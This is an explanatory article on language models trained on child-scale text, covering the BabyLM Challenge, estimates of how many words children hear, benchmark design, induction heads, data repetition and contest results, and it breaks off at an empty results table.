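# Language Models Trained Only on Child-Scale Curated Text: Competence and Safety

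## Child-scale text and what would count as useful competence

Language models are computer programs that learn to predict text. The ones behind today's chatbots owe much of their ability to the enormous amount of text they are trained on. Some researchers instead train models from scratch on a child-scale corpus of about 10 to 100 million words, roughly the number a child encounters by early adolescence or sooner. Much of this work centers on the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, in which teams build the best model they can with a fixed limit on the number of training words.

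Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, hoped for better models of how people acquire language, since a program that has processed thousands of lifetimes of text is a poor model of a toddler. They also wanted a test bed that a university could afford. Testing design choices at full scale is so expensive that poor ones persist. They repeat an anecdote that a basic setting in the training of BERT, a Google model from 2018, stayed badly tuned for years while hundreds of papers relied on it.

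Safety is not on their list of benefits, but it is why the idea appeals to some people who worry about AI. A model trained on text without instructions for making a weapon presumably cannot repeat them. This hope seems reasonable, but it depends on which feature of the training text would prevent harm, and on whether a model with so little knowledge can still do anything people want.

### How a model learns from text

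Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model takes a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "the dog chased the", a decent model assigns a fairly high probability to "cat" and almost none to "of". The training software then computes the surprisal, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 1 in 2 gives a surprisal of about 0.7, and 1 in 100 gives about 4.6. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the surprisal slightly lower, and repeats this for the whole corpus. Some models instead predict blanked-out tokens in the middle of a sentence. This first stage of training is called pretraining. The model gets no separate instruction in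 grammar or geography, so it learns them only as far as they help with prediction.

The average surprisal on fresh text is the model's loss, and it falls with the amount of training text in a regular way:

L(D) = E + B / D^β

Here D is the number of words, E is the unpredictability that no amount of training removes, and B and β are constants that researchers fit to the data. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted this curve to small models based on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI design. Frank trained them on transcripts of conversations with children, in nested samples from half a million to 24 million words, and measured surprisal on about 600 words that toddlers commonly learn. β was about 0.32. With that value, each doubling of the text removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss, and each halving of the avoidable loss takes almost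 nine times as much text.

The same study compared the models with vocabulary records for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. Children need fewer and fewer hearings to learn each new word. On a scale where 1 means that every hearing counts the same, Frank's estimates for children ran from 10.6 to 13.3, while words in the models clustered around 1. Training a model on a child-scale amount of text therefore does not make it learn from that text as a child would. Frank notes that the evidence rests on parents' reports and on statistical fit, but the difference is far too large for a measurement artifact to explain easily.

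An average also hides the difference between common and rare items. Subject-verb agreement occurs in almost every English sentence, so even a small corpus contains millions of examples. A fact that people mention once in a billion words will probably not appear in 100 million words, but would appear about 10,000 times in 10 trillion. This is some reason to expect a shortage of text to hurt knowledge more than grammar.

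In *BabyBabelLM*, which presents a collection of child-appropriate text in 45 languages, Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) put the training corpora of contemporary models above 10 trillion words. In August 2026, Frank described training on trillions of words as routine even for open-source models. At 100 million words per childhood, 10 trillion words is equivalent to 100,000 childhoods.

Comparisons of this sort often mix up words and tokens. The BabyLM website gives the training data of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, as 1.4 trillion words, "well over 10000" for every word that a 13-year-old has heard, but the 1.4 trillion is a count of tokens. In Frank's transcripts, 24 million words came to about 47 million tokens, or nearly two tokens a word, presumably because short utterances contain a lot of punctuation. A common rule of thumb for ordinary prose is four tokens to three words.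 Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens are therefore between 0.7 and 1.05 trillion words, or 7,000 to 10,500 times the 100 million words of a childhood. The mistake hardly matters when the gap is that large, but it matters more for small corpora, where "100 million tokens" may mean only 50 to 75 million words.

### How many words a child hears

Warstadt and colleagues got the figure of 100 million words by multiplying an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year by twelve years, which gives 24 to 84 million, and rounding up generously.

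The yearly estimate comes from recordings by the LENA Foundation. In *The LENA Natural Language Study* (Gilkerson and Richards, 2008), 329 children in the Denver area wore a recorder for whole days while software estimated how many adult words were spoken around them. The mean was 12,297 words in a twelve-hour day, with a standard deviation of 6,462. That is about 4.5 million words a year, or 58 million by the age of 13. One standard deviation either way gives 2.1 to 6.8 million a year, very close to the range the BabyLM organisers use.

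None of these children was older than four. *Mapping the early language environment using all-day recordings and automated analysis* (Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues, 2017), the published version that the organisers cite, also stops at 48 months. Estimates for later ages are extrapolated by assuming that a ten-year-old hears about as much talk as a toddler does. The assumption holds up well within the recorded ages, since adult word counts barely changed after early infancy. But it leaves out reading, which could be a large part of an older child's total.

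Other recordings support the average but show wide variation between families. Brushe, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year*, found that Australian six-month-olds heard 1,052 words an hour, almost the same as the 1,041 in Denver. Their families ranged from 2,958 to 45,849 words a day. Each family recorded only one day at each age, so long-run differences between children are probably smaller than this fifteenfold spread.

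Counts from manual transcripts are higher. Frank takes 1,537 words an hour from transcripts of 42 children's days and assumes twelve waking hours a day, which gives 561,000 words a month and, if the rate never changed, about 88 million by age 13. An older, much-cited study by Betty Hart and Todd Risley implies 10 to 33 million words by age three, according to *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023). That study has well-known weaknesses. It covered 42 Kansas families, only six of them on welfare, and, as Brushe and colleagues note, the researchers taped one hour a month, usually in the early evening, when families talk most.

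Estimates of children's language input depend about as much on what counts as input as on how it is measured. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, studied 24 young children in lowland Bolivia. Their estimate of verbal input was four times as high when they included overlapping and background voices as when they included only near and clear speech. The BabyLM budget uses a broad definition that includes overheard talk.

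*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) suggests outer limits of 100,000 to a million words a month. By age 13, that adds up to 16 to 156 million words of speech. A child who reads two or three books a week adds more than 10 million words a year, which could bring the top of the range to around 250 million. So 100 million words is plausible for a childhood with a lot of talk, while a 10-million-word corpus is closer to the first two to five years. The estimates for age 13 vary more than tenfold, but a model trained on 10 trillion words still receives somewhere between 40,000 and 600,000 times as many words as a child.

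### Quantity, content and source

"Child-scale" describes only the amount of text. Developers often also restrict its content and source. The content may be limited to simple words and everyday topics, or to child-directed speech, which is what caregivers say to children. The source may be people or another language model. These three restrictions are independent, so a developer could train on 100 million words of tax law or ten billion words of children's stories.

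Most transcripts of caregivers' speech come from CHILDES, a public archive of recorded conversations with children. The sentences are very short. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) found an average of 4.5 tokens, compared with 15.1 in an ordinary training corpus. Jumelet and colleagues add that the speech is very repetitive and mostly about the child's immediate surroundings. The transcripts are also scarce. Warstadt and colleagues knew of fewer than 10 million transcribed words in English, and the 24 million that Frank used include what the children said.

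The BabyLM competition restricts the amount of training text more strictly than its content. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the corpus in which 28.4 million of 100 million words come from CHILDES and the rest from film subtitles, children's stories, adult conversation and simplified encyclopedia articles. The limit applies to distinct text, and a competing model may train on that text about ten times, whereas no child hears every sentence of their childhood that often. People wrote or spoke all of the official corpus, but the 2026 rules also let teams substitute other text, including text generated by a larger model, provided that the total stays under the limit. The larger model's own training data does not count, so an entry can stay within 100 million words while indirectly drawing on trillions.

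TinyStories, the best-known collection of synthetic stories, consists of short tales that a large model wrote using a small child's vocabulary. Its content is severely restricted, but its size depends only on how much text someone pays to generate. Jumelet and colleagues excluded such text from their collection because other researchers had found that it has fewer rare words and constructions than human language, more uniform sentences and less natural conversation.

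These differences limit what we can conclude from any one result. If a model writes good stories after training on TinyStories, that is evidence about very simple, regular text, and we shouldn't expect the same from an equal amount of real household talk. The safety argument has the same problem. Restricting content might keep out dangerous knowledge at any scale, which would make a small training set unnecessary, while restricting quantity might make a model harmless mainly by making it incapable.

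### Grammar, knowledge and three levels of usefulness

Researchers in this field distinguish formal competence from functional competence. Jumelet and colleagues, following earlier work by Kyle Mahowald and others, define formal competence as knowledge of linguistic rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table," preferring "are" to "is" despite the singular "cabinet" right before the verb takes formal competence. Working out that someone who wants to open the cabinet should go to the table first takes functional competence. A model can be good at one and very poor at the other, so the claim that a small model "knows English" is ambiguous.

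Usefulness also comes in degrees, which can be divided into three levels. The lowest is fluency within a narrow domain, as when a model can write a grammatical and coherent bedtime story but can do nothing else. This requires formal competence and a little functional competence about a small world.

At the second level, a model can be adapted to one narrow task, such as sorting customer complaints by topic. A developer does this by fine-tuning the pretrained model, which means training it further on labelled examples. These examples supply much of what the model did not learn in pretraining.

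The highest level is a general assistant, which gives relevant and correct answers to requests its developers did not foresee. This takes broad knowledge, some reasoning and usually in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt without any change to the model's weights. In 2023 Frank wrote that models trained on human-like amounts of text had no in-context learning and produced "incoherent 'autocomplete'-like behaviors" at best. His judgement of their coherence seems harsh, given the competence of the TinyStories models that the same article mentions, but his claim about in-context learning has held up better. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) tried to replace fine-tuning with prompts in their evaluation and gave up, because models of this size did not learn reliably from prompts.

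### What the benchmarks ask

Five benchmarks supply most of the scores in this field. Four are zero-shot tests, which a model takes with no training on the task. On these tests, the model passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to the right text than to the alternatives. The fifth, GLUE, involves fine-tuning. The examples below illustrate each benchmark's general format but are not actual items.

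| Benchmark | What it tests | Example | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | English grammar, through minimal pairs: two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of them acceptable | "The boys hurt themselves" against "The boys hurt himself" | 50% |
| EWoK | Basic knowledge of the physical and social world | "Ana has the ball" should be more probable after "Tom gave Ana the ball" than after "Ana gave Tom the ball" | 50% |
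| COMPS | Properties of things, and whether a new member of a category inherits them | "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug has feathers" against "A wug is a trout. Therefore, a wug has feathers" | 50% |
| Entity Tracking | Keeping track of what is where | Box 1 holds a key and Box 2 a cup. Someone moves the key to Box 2. The right continuation says that Box 2 holds the cup and the key | 20%, with five options |
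| GLUE | Several language-understanding tasks, after fine-tuning on each | Does "A man is playing a guitar" imply "A man is making music"? | Varies by task: 50% with two possible answers, 33% with three |

BLiMP measures formal competence. EWoK, COMPS and Entity Tracking test parts of functional competence, but they are undemanding because a model can rank two sentences correctly and still be unable to produce either one when asked. GLUE tests the second level of usefulness, adaptation to a narrow task.

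The chance levels can also mislead. On Entity Tracking, Charpentier and colleagues built the wrong options partly from a box's earlier contents and from the contents of its neighbour. A model with a crude habit, such as favouring whatever the text mentioned last, could therefore score well above or below 20% without tracking anything. On GLUE, always giving the most common answer can beat random guessing when the answers are unevenly distributed. None of the five involves judging a model's reply to an open-ended request, so even an excellent average would not show whether the model could work as a general assistant.

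## How much text each ability needs

Training the same kind of model on increasing amounts of text and testing each version can show what a small corpus leaves out. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues did this in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2021) for RoBERTa, a 2019 refinement of BERT that learns by predicting blanked-out tokens. They trained twelve models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. They compared these with the original RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, and with three untrained copies that had random weights.

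### Grammar levels off before knowledge

For each test, Zhang and colleagues fitted a learning curve:

P(n) = P∞ − (P∞ − P₀) · e^(−α·n^β)

Here n is the number of words, P₀ is the score without training, P∞ is the score that the curve approaches as n grows, and α and β set where the curve rises and how steeply. A model has made 90% of the possible improvement when its score has moved 90% of the way from P₀ to P∞. P∞ can be well below a perfect score.

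Researchers used several kinds of test. In probing, they freeze the model and train a small classifier on its internal activity to see whether a feature such as a word's part of speech can be read from it. LAMA has more than 50,000 fill-in-the-blank statements, and the model scores only if its first choice is correct. SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, also involves fine-tuning.

| Ability | Test | When it improves |
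|---|---|---|
| Agreement, as in "the boys hurt themselves" | BLiMP | Almost entirely between 1 and 10 million words |
| Syntactic features, such as parts of speech | Probing | 90% of the gain by about 10 million words |
| Questions and other long-distance constructions | BLiMP | 90% of the gain between 1 and 100 million words |
| Facts | LAMA | Fastest after 100 million words |
| Resolving pronouns by common sense | Probing (Winograd task) | Mostly between 1 and 30 billion words |
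| Language understanding after fine-tuning | SuperGLUE | Fastest after 1 billion words on most tasks, and still rising at 30 billion |

The pattern fits the expectation that a shortage of text hurts knowledge more than grammar. The differences within grammar also make sense. In "Which book did Ana say that Tom read?", the model has to connect "read" with "Which book" at the other end of the sentence, and such sentences are rarer than ones with a subject and a verb. The models never learned a few subtle contrasts. People accept "Nobody ate more than two cookies" but not "Nobody ate at least two cookies", and even the model trained on 30 billion words did poorly on the category of tests that includes this pair.

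The models' grammar scores level off below human scores. At 100 million words the models were still 9 points behind people on BLiMP, and training on 300 times as much text narrowed the gap by 6 points. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews a series of later child-scale models and finds that they also generally score below people on grammar.

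The finding about SuperGLUE is less certain than the one about grammar. Zhang and colleagues discuss a conflicting result from Raffel and others (2020), whose models did about as well on such tasks with 500 million tokens as with 34 billion words. Raffel's models were larger and trained for a fixed, very long time, whereas the RoBERTa models trained only until their predictions on fresh text stopped improving. The original RoBERTa's corpus also included news and web pages, so the last step of each curve reflects a change in the kind of text as well as the amount. The billion-word figure therefore probably reflects one training recipe rather than a hard threshold for understanding.

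It is also unclear what the extra text teaches. It seems to teach more than facts, since SuperGLUE scores kept climbing where the LAMA curve had begun to slow. One possibility is that it teaches models to favour grammatical rules over superficial ones. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), an earlier study of the same family of models, fine-tuned models on examples that fitted both kinds of rule and then checked which one they had learned. RoBERTa began to favour the grammatical rule only somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words of pretraining text. A child-scale model may therefore encode grammar well but still rely on a shortcut, such as the presence of a particular word, when a developer adapts it to a task. This would make it less useful for narrow applications.

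Later studies mostly confirm the split. *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (2021) applied other tests to the same twelve small models. On three of six syntactic test suites, models trained on less text did as well as or better than those trained on more, but more text generally helped in applications. The best recent measurements at child scale come from *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026), which trained models of many sizes on 10 to 100 million words to find the best size for each amount of text. Going from 10 to 100 million words raised the best ordinary model's BLiMP score from 70% to 80%. On COMPS, which tests knowledge of everyday concepts, the score rose from 53%, barely above chance, to 61%. The largest change was on LAMBADA, where a model has to use a whole passage to guess its last word.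 The right word was among the model's top five guesses 12% of the time after 10 million words and 50% after 100 million.

The tenfold range that "child-scale" covers matters a good deal, and some abilities seem to start improving late within it. When Charpentier and colleagues tracked contest entries during training, BLiMP scores rose from the start, but the models' past tenses for invented verbs began to become more like people's only after the first 10 to 50 million words. These counts include repeated passes over the same text, so they measure the amount of training as well as the amount of text.

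### Learning from the prompt

None of these tests measures in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. The best-understood mechanism for it is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied in 34 models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head is a kind of attention head, a component that lets a model fetch information from earlier tokens while processing the current one. It works together with another head in an earlier layer.

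Suppose that a story introduces a character called Zorvath, a name the model has never met, and that the tokenizer splits it into "Zor" and "vath". The process then goes as follows:

1. The earlier head copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "vath" now carries a record that "Zor" came just before.
2. Some sentences later, "Zor" turns up again.
3. The induction head searches the preceding text for a position with the record "Zor came just before", and finds "vath".
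4. It raises the probability of "vath" as the next token.

The trick works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it doesn't require any knowledge of the name. Olsson and colleagues suspect that a looser version explains much of what models can do with prompts. If a prompt pairs "happy" with "positive" and "awful" with "negative", and then gives "delightful", a head that matches similar words could attend to "happy" and copy "positive".

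The evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning is strongest for very small models. Removing the heads from these models greatly reduced in-context learning. Single-layer models, which cannot form the two-step circuit, never acquired much of the ability until a small change to the architecture let one layer form the circuit. For large models, the evidence is mainly that the heads and the ability appear together. The researchers defined in-context learning broadly, as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. That difference in surprisal jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training.

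If that window applied to all models, child-scale training could not work for this purpose, because even ten passes over the full BabyLM corpus come to only about 1.3 billion tokens. Charpentier and colleagues cite the window to explain why they could not replace fine-tuning with prompts in their evaluation, as they had hoped to do to save participants computing time. Instead, they reduced the computation needed for fine-tuning by capping each task at 10,000 training examples and dropping tasks whose scores closely tracked another's.

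The window turns out to depend heavily on how developers train the model. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, saw induction heads appear at around 64 million tokens in small GPT-2 models, against about 2 billion in Pythia, a family of open research models. The improvement in in-context learning followed, by a similar definition to Olsson's. (As the title suggests, it came at a price. At about the same point, the models' surprisal stopped becoming a better predictor of how long people take to read each word, and on most of the reading data it then got worse.)

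A follow-up gives a formula. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B, which is the number of passages that a model processes between two adjustments of its weights, and the context size C, which is the length of each passage in tokens. The heads appeared after about

N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38

tokens, where T is a constant of roughly 574,000. Predictions from the formula correlated at 0.986 with what they observed, and the number of parameters in the model made no significant difference. With 512 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, the heads should form after about 400 million tokens. With 16 such passages, 46 million tokens are enough.

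The BabyLM organisers' own GPT-2 baseline used batches of 16 passages of 512 tokens. For this baseline, the formula gives 574,000 × 5.7 × 10.7, or about 35 million tokens. That is about 27 million words, roughly a quarter of the way through the first of ten passes. The estimate could be well off, because Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to fresh web text and the baseline's other settings were different. But the true figure would have to be nearly forty times as high for training to end before the heads formed.

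The kind of text also matters. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial corpora and controlled how often a token recurred within a passage and how reliably the same token followed it. Reliability mattered more than frequency. When a tenth of all tokens were recurrences, heads formed as long as the earlier continuation came back at least 30% of the time. When it came back only 10% of the time, heads did not form however often tokens recurred. The paper also summarises earlier image-classification experiments, which found that "bursty" data, where similar items come in clusters, encourages in-context learning. In principle, a developer could therefore get the ability from less text by arranging it differently.

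In ordinary text, no induction heads formed when passages had 16 tokens or fewer, presumably because so little recurs in such a short stretch. Utterances in CHILDES are usually much shorter than that, so a developer who fed them to a model one by one might prevent the heads from forming. Very long passages delay the heads instead. The formula requires more tokens as C grows, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that longer contexts slow their formation.

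Prompting may have failed, even though the models probably had induction heads, because induction heads are the wrong mechanism. Aoyama and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt in which models relied mainly on a different set of heads, called function vector heads, to learn a task from a few examples. Another likely reason is that a prompt can only draw on abilities a model already has. If a model has not learned to judge whether one sentence implies another, examples of the task in a prompt will not help much. The 2.5-billion-token figure is therefore a poor explanation for the organisers' result, though the result is still evidence against using such models as assistants.

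### How far computation can replace text

Researchers who cannot get more text can still spend more computing time on the text they have. The simplest way is to repeat it. Muennighoff and others (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, proposed a formula for how much repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of distinct text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. With the constant R* estimated at about 15, the first few repeats are almost as useful as new text, and later ones are less and less useful. Ten passes over 100 million words (R = 9) are equivalent to about 780 million words of fresh text, and more passes can never raise that figure above 1.6 billion.

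Even this is too optimistic, because the formula implies that further repetition never does harm. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that it does. They used 200 million tokens of web text (about 150 million words, not far above child scale) and assumed unlimited computing power. After enough passes their models began to overfit, learning the peculiarities of the training text and getting worse at predicting other text. Making the model bigger had the same effect, and one with 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable weights) did worse than one with 600 million. The best combination of size and passes gave a loss of 3.75.

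Three changes brought it down considerably. The first was stronger weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every update, so that only patterns the text keeps reinforcing survive. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With it, bigger models were always better, and the loss followed a simple curve:

L(N) = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

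N is the number of parameters in billions. An infinitely large model would reach 3.43, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters gets within about 0.04 of that, so a larger one would gain little.

The second change was to train several models separately on the same text and average their predictions, which is called an ensemble. Each model presumably learns somewhat different regularities. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the curve predicts for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues estimate that an ensemble of infinitely many infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17.

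An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, so the third change was distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of an existing one, called the teacher. The researchers had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single small model on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Text generated by a single model also helped to train a better copy of that model. Neither teacher used outside text, unlike the teachers in some BabyLM entries, so the gains came from the same 200 million tokens.

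Kim and colleagues also measured the gain as data efficiency, meaning how much text the ordinary recipe would need to reach the same loss. For the full method, it would need 5.17 times as much, but that figure is for the infinite limit, which nobody can build. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, had a multiplier of 3.75. They also report a multiplier of 17.5 for mathematics, but that came from further training of a Llama model that Meta had already pretrained at full scale, so it has little bearing on models trained from scratch.

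Gülbahar and colleagues tried a different way of using extra computation, with a recursive transformer. It passes each token through the same layer repeatedly, whereas an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, uses a stack of different layers. This lets the model do more work per token without adding weights that could memorise the corpus. The team also compressed the model's vocabulary table, which can take up most of the weights in a very small model.

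Recursive models, which run text through the same layer repeatedly, scored only slightly higher than ordinary ones. At 10 million words, a recursive model averaged 45.8% on BLiMP, COMPS and LAMBADA, against 45.1% for the best ordinary model. At 100 million words the scores were 63.9% and 63.5%, although the recursive model had only a third as many parameters. In a separate test at 10 million words, scores peaked at 16 rounds through the layer and then fell slightly. Using the same computation to train an ordinary model for more passes made results worse at both 10 million and 100 million words. On these benchmarks, extra computation seems to stop helping fairly quickly when the corpus is small.

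### What a fivefold gain is worth

If Kim's multiplier of 5.17 carried over in full to a corpus of 100 million words, the corpus would be equivalent to 517 million words. A general assistant trains on more than 10 trillion, so the shortfall would drop from a factor of 100,000 to about 19,000. With the multiplier of 3.75 that Kim measured on real models, it would drop to about 27,000. Closing the gap entirely would take seven separate fivefold improvements that each kept their full effect when combined. Even 517 million words is less than the roughly one billion after which Zhang and colleagues saw SuperGLUE scores rise fastest.

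A model can be useful without matching a frontier model's loss. The multiplier is also an imperfect measure of ability because it measures loss, which a model can lower by getting slightly better at predicting commas. In Kim's experiments, though, the gains did carry over to ability. The best ensemble beat the best model without extra weight decay by an average of 9% on three sets of fairly easy questions about science and everyday physical situations.

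In another experiment they did not. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models first on material that was not language, and then on child-appropriate text in English, Dutch and Chinese. They reasoned that a model might learn general patterns, such as nesting or repetition, and reuse them. The first-stage material included piano music, protein sequences, sentences from artificial grammars, and cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to simple rules.

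Models trained first on music, artificial grammars or the simpler cellular automata matched the loss of an ordinary model with about 60% of the tokens, even counting the non-linguistic ones, a data-efficiency multiplier of about 1.7. Yet average benchmark scores hardly changed, and scores on tests of syntax, where nested structure ought to help most, rose by two points at best. Even sequences of random numbers lowered the loss somewhat, which suggests that part of the benefit came from better-adjusted starting weights rather than from structure. Extra English text from Wikipedia lowered the loss much further and raised zero-shot test scores by about 1.2 points.

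Learning curves have a second limitation: each describes one training recipe and cannot rule out a better one, so small corpora may teach more than the curves suggest. Extrapolating from the ordinary recipe at 200 million tokens would have put the best possible loss at about 3.75, but applying a standard technique more strongly produced a lower loss. The seven fivefold improvements may therefore be more plausible than they sound, especially for grammar and for reasoning about familiar situations, since children manage both on this much language (with the help of eyes, hands and other people).

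Facts are different because a better method cannot supply one that the corpus neither states nor implies, though it can help a model remember what it read once or work out what follows from it. For example, if 100 million words of household talk and children's stories never mention the boiling point of ethanol, more weight decay will not teach it to the model.

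## The BabyLM Challenge, an open competition under a fixed word budget

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to find better ways to train language models. Teams train on at most 10 million words (the Strict-Small track) or 100 million words (the Strict track), and the organisers compare the resulting models on the same tests.

### The rules

The organisers supply a corpus for each track. Charpentier and colleagues give the composition of the 100-million-word version for 2025, in rounded figures:

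| Source | Kind of text | Million words |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | Child-directed speech | 29 |
| Project Gutenberg | Children's stories | 26 |
| OpenSubtitles | Film subtitles | 20 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | Simplified encyclopedia articles | 15 |
| British National Corpus | Conversations | 8 |
| Switchboard | Telephone conversations | 1 |

The 2026 version has almost the same proportions, although the organisers first removed toxic passages.

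Because teams may substitute other text, two entries in the same track may have no training text in common.

At first, the challenge did not limit how many times a model could go through its text. More passes improved scores in 2024, which favoured teams with more computing power. Since 2025, a Strict-Small model may train on at most 100 million words in total, counting repeats, and a Strict model on at most 1 billion, which allows ten passes through a full-sized corpus. Gul and colleagues decided against capping computation itself, partly because they doubt that any entry uses more than a child's brain does.

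The organisers add hidden tasks shortly before the deadline to discourage teams from tuning their models to the tests. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), an entry whose models learn how to split words, reports that the 2026 hidden tasks included the English part of Global PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations.

For the 2026 round, Gul and colleagues also merged the separate tracks for models that learn from pictures or from a teacher model into the main tracks. They did so because few teams had entered, no picture-trained model had beaten the organisers' baselines, and no teacher-trained model had beaten the best Strict entries. An entry may use its teacher's weights or token probabilities only if the teacher's training text counts towards the word limit.

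A new Multilingual track allows 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese in any proportion. The same content takes different amounts of text in each language, so the organisers adjust the counts, treating 100 megabytes of English as equivalent to about 105 of Dutch or 99 of Chinese.

### What a contest can establish

If one entry reaches a certain score after training on 100 million words, 100 million words are enough for that score. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on extrapolating from a mediocre training recipe. But it sets only a lower bound on the score possible with 100 million words, since a better recipe may turn up next year. The bound may also be loose, since only four participants entered the Strict track in 2025.

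Rankings are much less useful for explaining why an entry did well. A typical entry changes the architecture, the tokenizer, the training text and a dozen settings at once, and its team submits the best of many attempts. Bazin and colleagues distinguish the contest's engineering aim of training models more efficiently from its scientific aim of building models similar enough to people that we can learn about people from experiments on the models. A ranking directly serves the first aim, but the second requires experiments that change one thing at a time, which some entrants run alongside their submissions.

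### 2023: a better BERT and hundreds of passes

The first round drew more than 30 entries. The winners belonged to the LTG-BERT family, which David Samuel and others had designed for training on the 100 million words of the British National Corpus. Like BERT, LTG-BERT learns by filling in blanks. Charpentier and colleagues list four changes that later research had suggested:

- **Disentangled attention.** The model represents what a token is and where it stands separately, and takes both into account when it decides which other tokens matter.
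- **Extra normalisation.** The model rescales its internal signals both before and after each main processing step, which keeps training stable.
- **Span masking.** The training software blanks out runs of neighbouring tokens as well as single ones. If it blanked only the second half of "Zorvath", the first half would give the answer away.
- **Gated activations.** Inside each layer, one set of signals controls how much of another set passes through.

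None of these is related to how children learn. The winning variant, ELC-BERT, added another engineering change: learned weights that set how much each layer draws on every earlier layer.

Warstadt and colleagues reported that the LTG-BERT entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The result is an average over the contest's own tests, which focus heavily on grammar and cover very little factual knowledge.

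The winners also trained on their text hundreds of times. By the formula from Muennighoff and others, Llama 2 would have the equivalent of several hundred times as much text even if the winners made unlimited passes. The formula may understate the value of repetition here, because it describes models that predict the next token. A model that fills in blanks gets a new exercise whenever the blanks change. A twenty-word sentence has 1,140 possible sets of three blanks, while next-token prediction repeats the same exercises on every pass.

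### 2024: one network, two objectives

The second round of the BabyLM Challenge had improved text corpora and a new collection of captioned pictures (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*). GPT-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won.

GPT-BERT combines the two main ways of training a language model, which are predicting the next token and filling in blanks. A model trained to predict the next token can write text but can use only the words that came before, while one trained to fill in blanks can use the words on both sides but is awkward to write with. One network cannot easily learn both, because a BERT-type model outputs the missing token at the position of the blank, while a GPT-type model outputs each token one position before the place where it belongs.

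GPT-BERT removes this mismatch by shifting the blank-filling answers by one position. Take the sentence "The dog chased the cat":

1. For the blank-filling exercise, the software hides "chased" and lets every position see the whole remaining sentence, "The dog ___ the cat".
2. BERT would have to produce "chased" at the third position, where the blank is. GPT-BERT has to produce it at the second position, where "dog" is.
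3. For the next-token exercise, the software hides nothing, but each position sees only itself and what came before. At the position of "dog", the model again has to produce "chased".
4. The output at any position therefore always means "the token after this one". The two exercises differ only in what the model can see, so a single set of weights can learn from both.

The finished model can write from left to right or fill in gaps. For the 2025 round, the organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the new ten-pass limit as a baseline, in three versions. They gave the two exercises equal shares in one version and a ratio of 15 to 1 in the others, once in each direction. They then scored each version both ways. The figures below are averages over the contest's language tasks after training on 100 million words:

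| Training mix | Scored by filling in blanks | Scored from left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly next-token prediction | 62.0 | 60.2 |
| Equal shares | 62.7 | 60.1 |
| Mostly blank-filling | 63.0 | 57.8 |

The mix hardly matters if the model is scored by filling in blanks. Even the version that spent only a sixteenth of its training on blanks scored better this way than when it read from left to right, presumably because it could use the words on both sides of each blank. Some of the advantage of BERT-type models in this contest therefore comes from the scoring method, and a model that has to write text does not get that advantage.

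The organisers also trained an ordinary GPT-2 on the same corpus for the same ten passes. It scored 55.4, which is 7.6 points below the best GPT-BERT. This gap probably overstates the benefit of GPT-BERT's architecture and double objective. Charpentier and colleagues describe the GPT-2 model as a naive baseline, and its learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, peaked at less than a hundredth of GPT-BERT's.

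### 2025: ten passes for everyone

The third round received 32 models, 15 of them in the Strict-Small track and seven in the Strict track. The organisers awarded separate prizes for language tasks and for human-likeness, which covers such things as how well a model's surprisal predicts people's reading times. On the language tasks, the best entries compared with the baselines as follows:

| Track | Best entry | Score | Best baseline | Score |
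|---|---|---|---|---|
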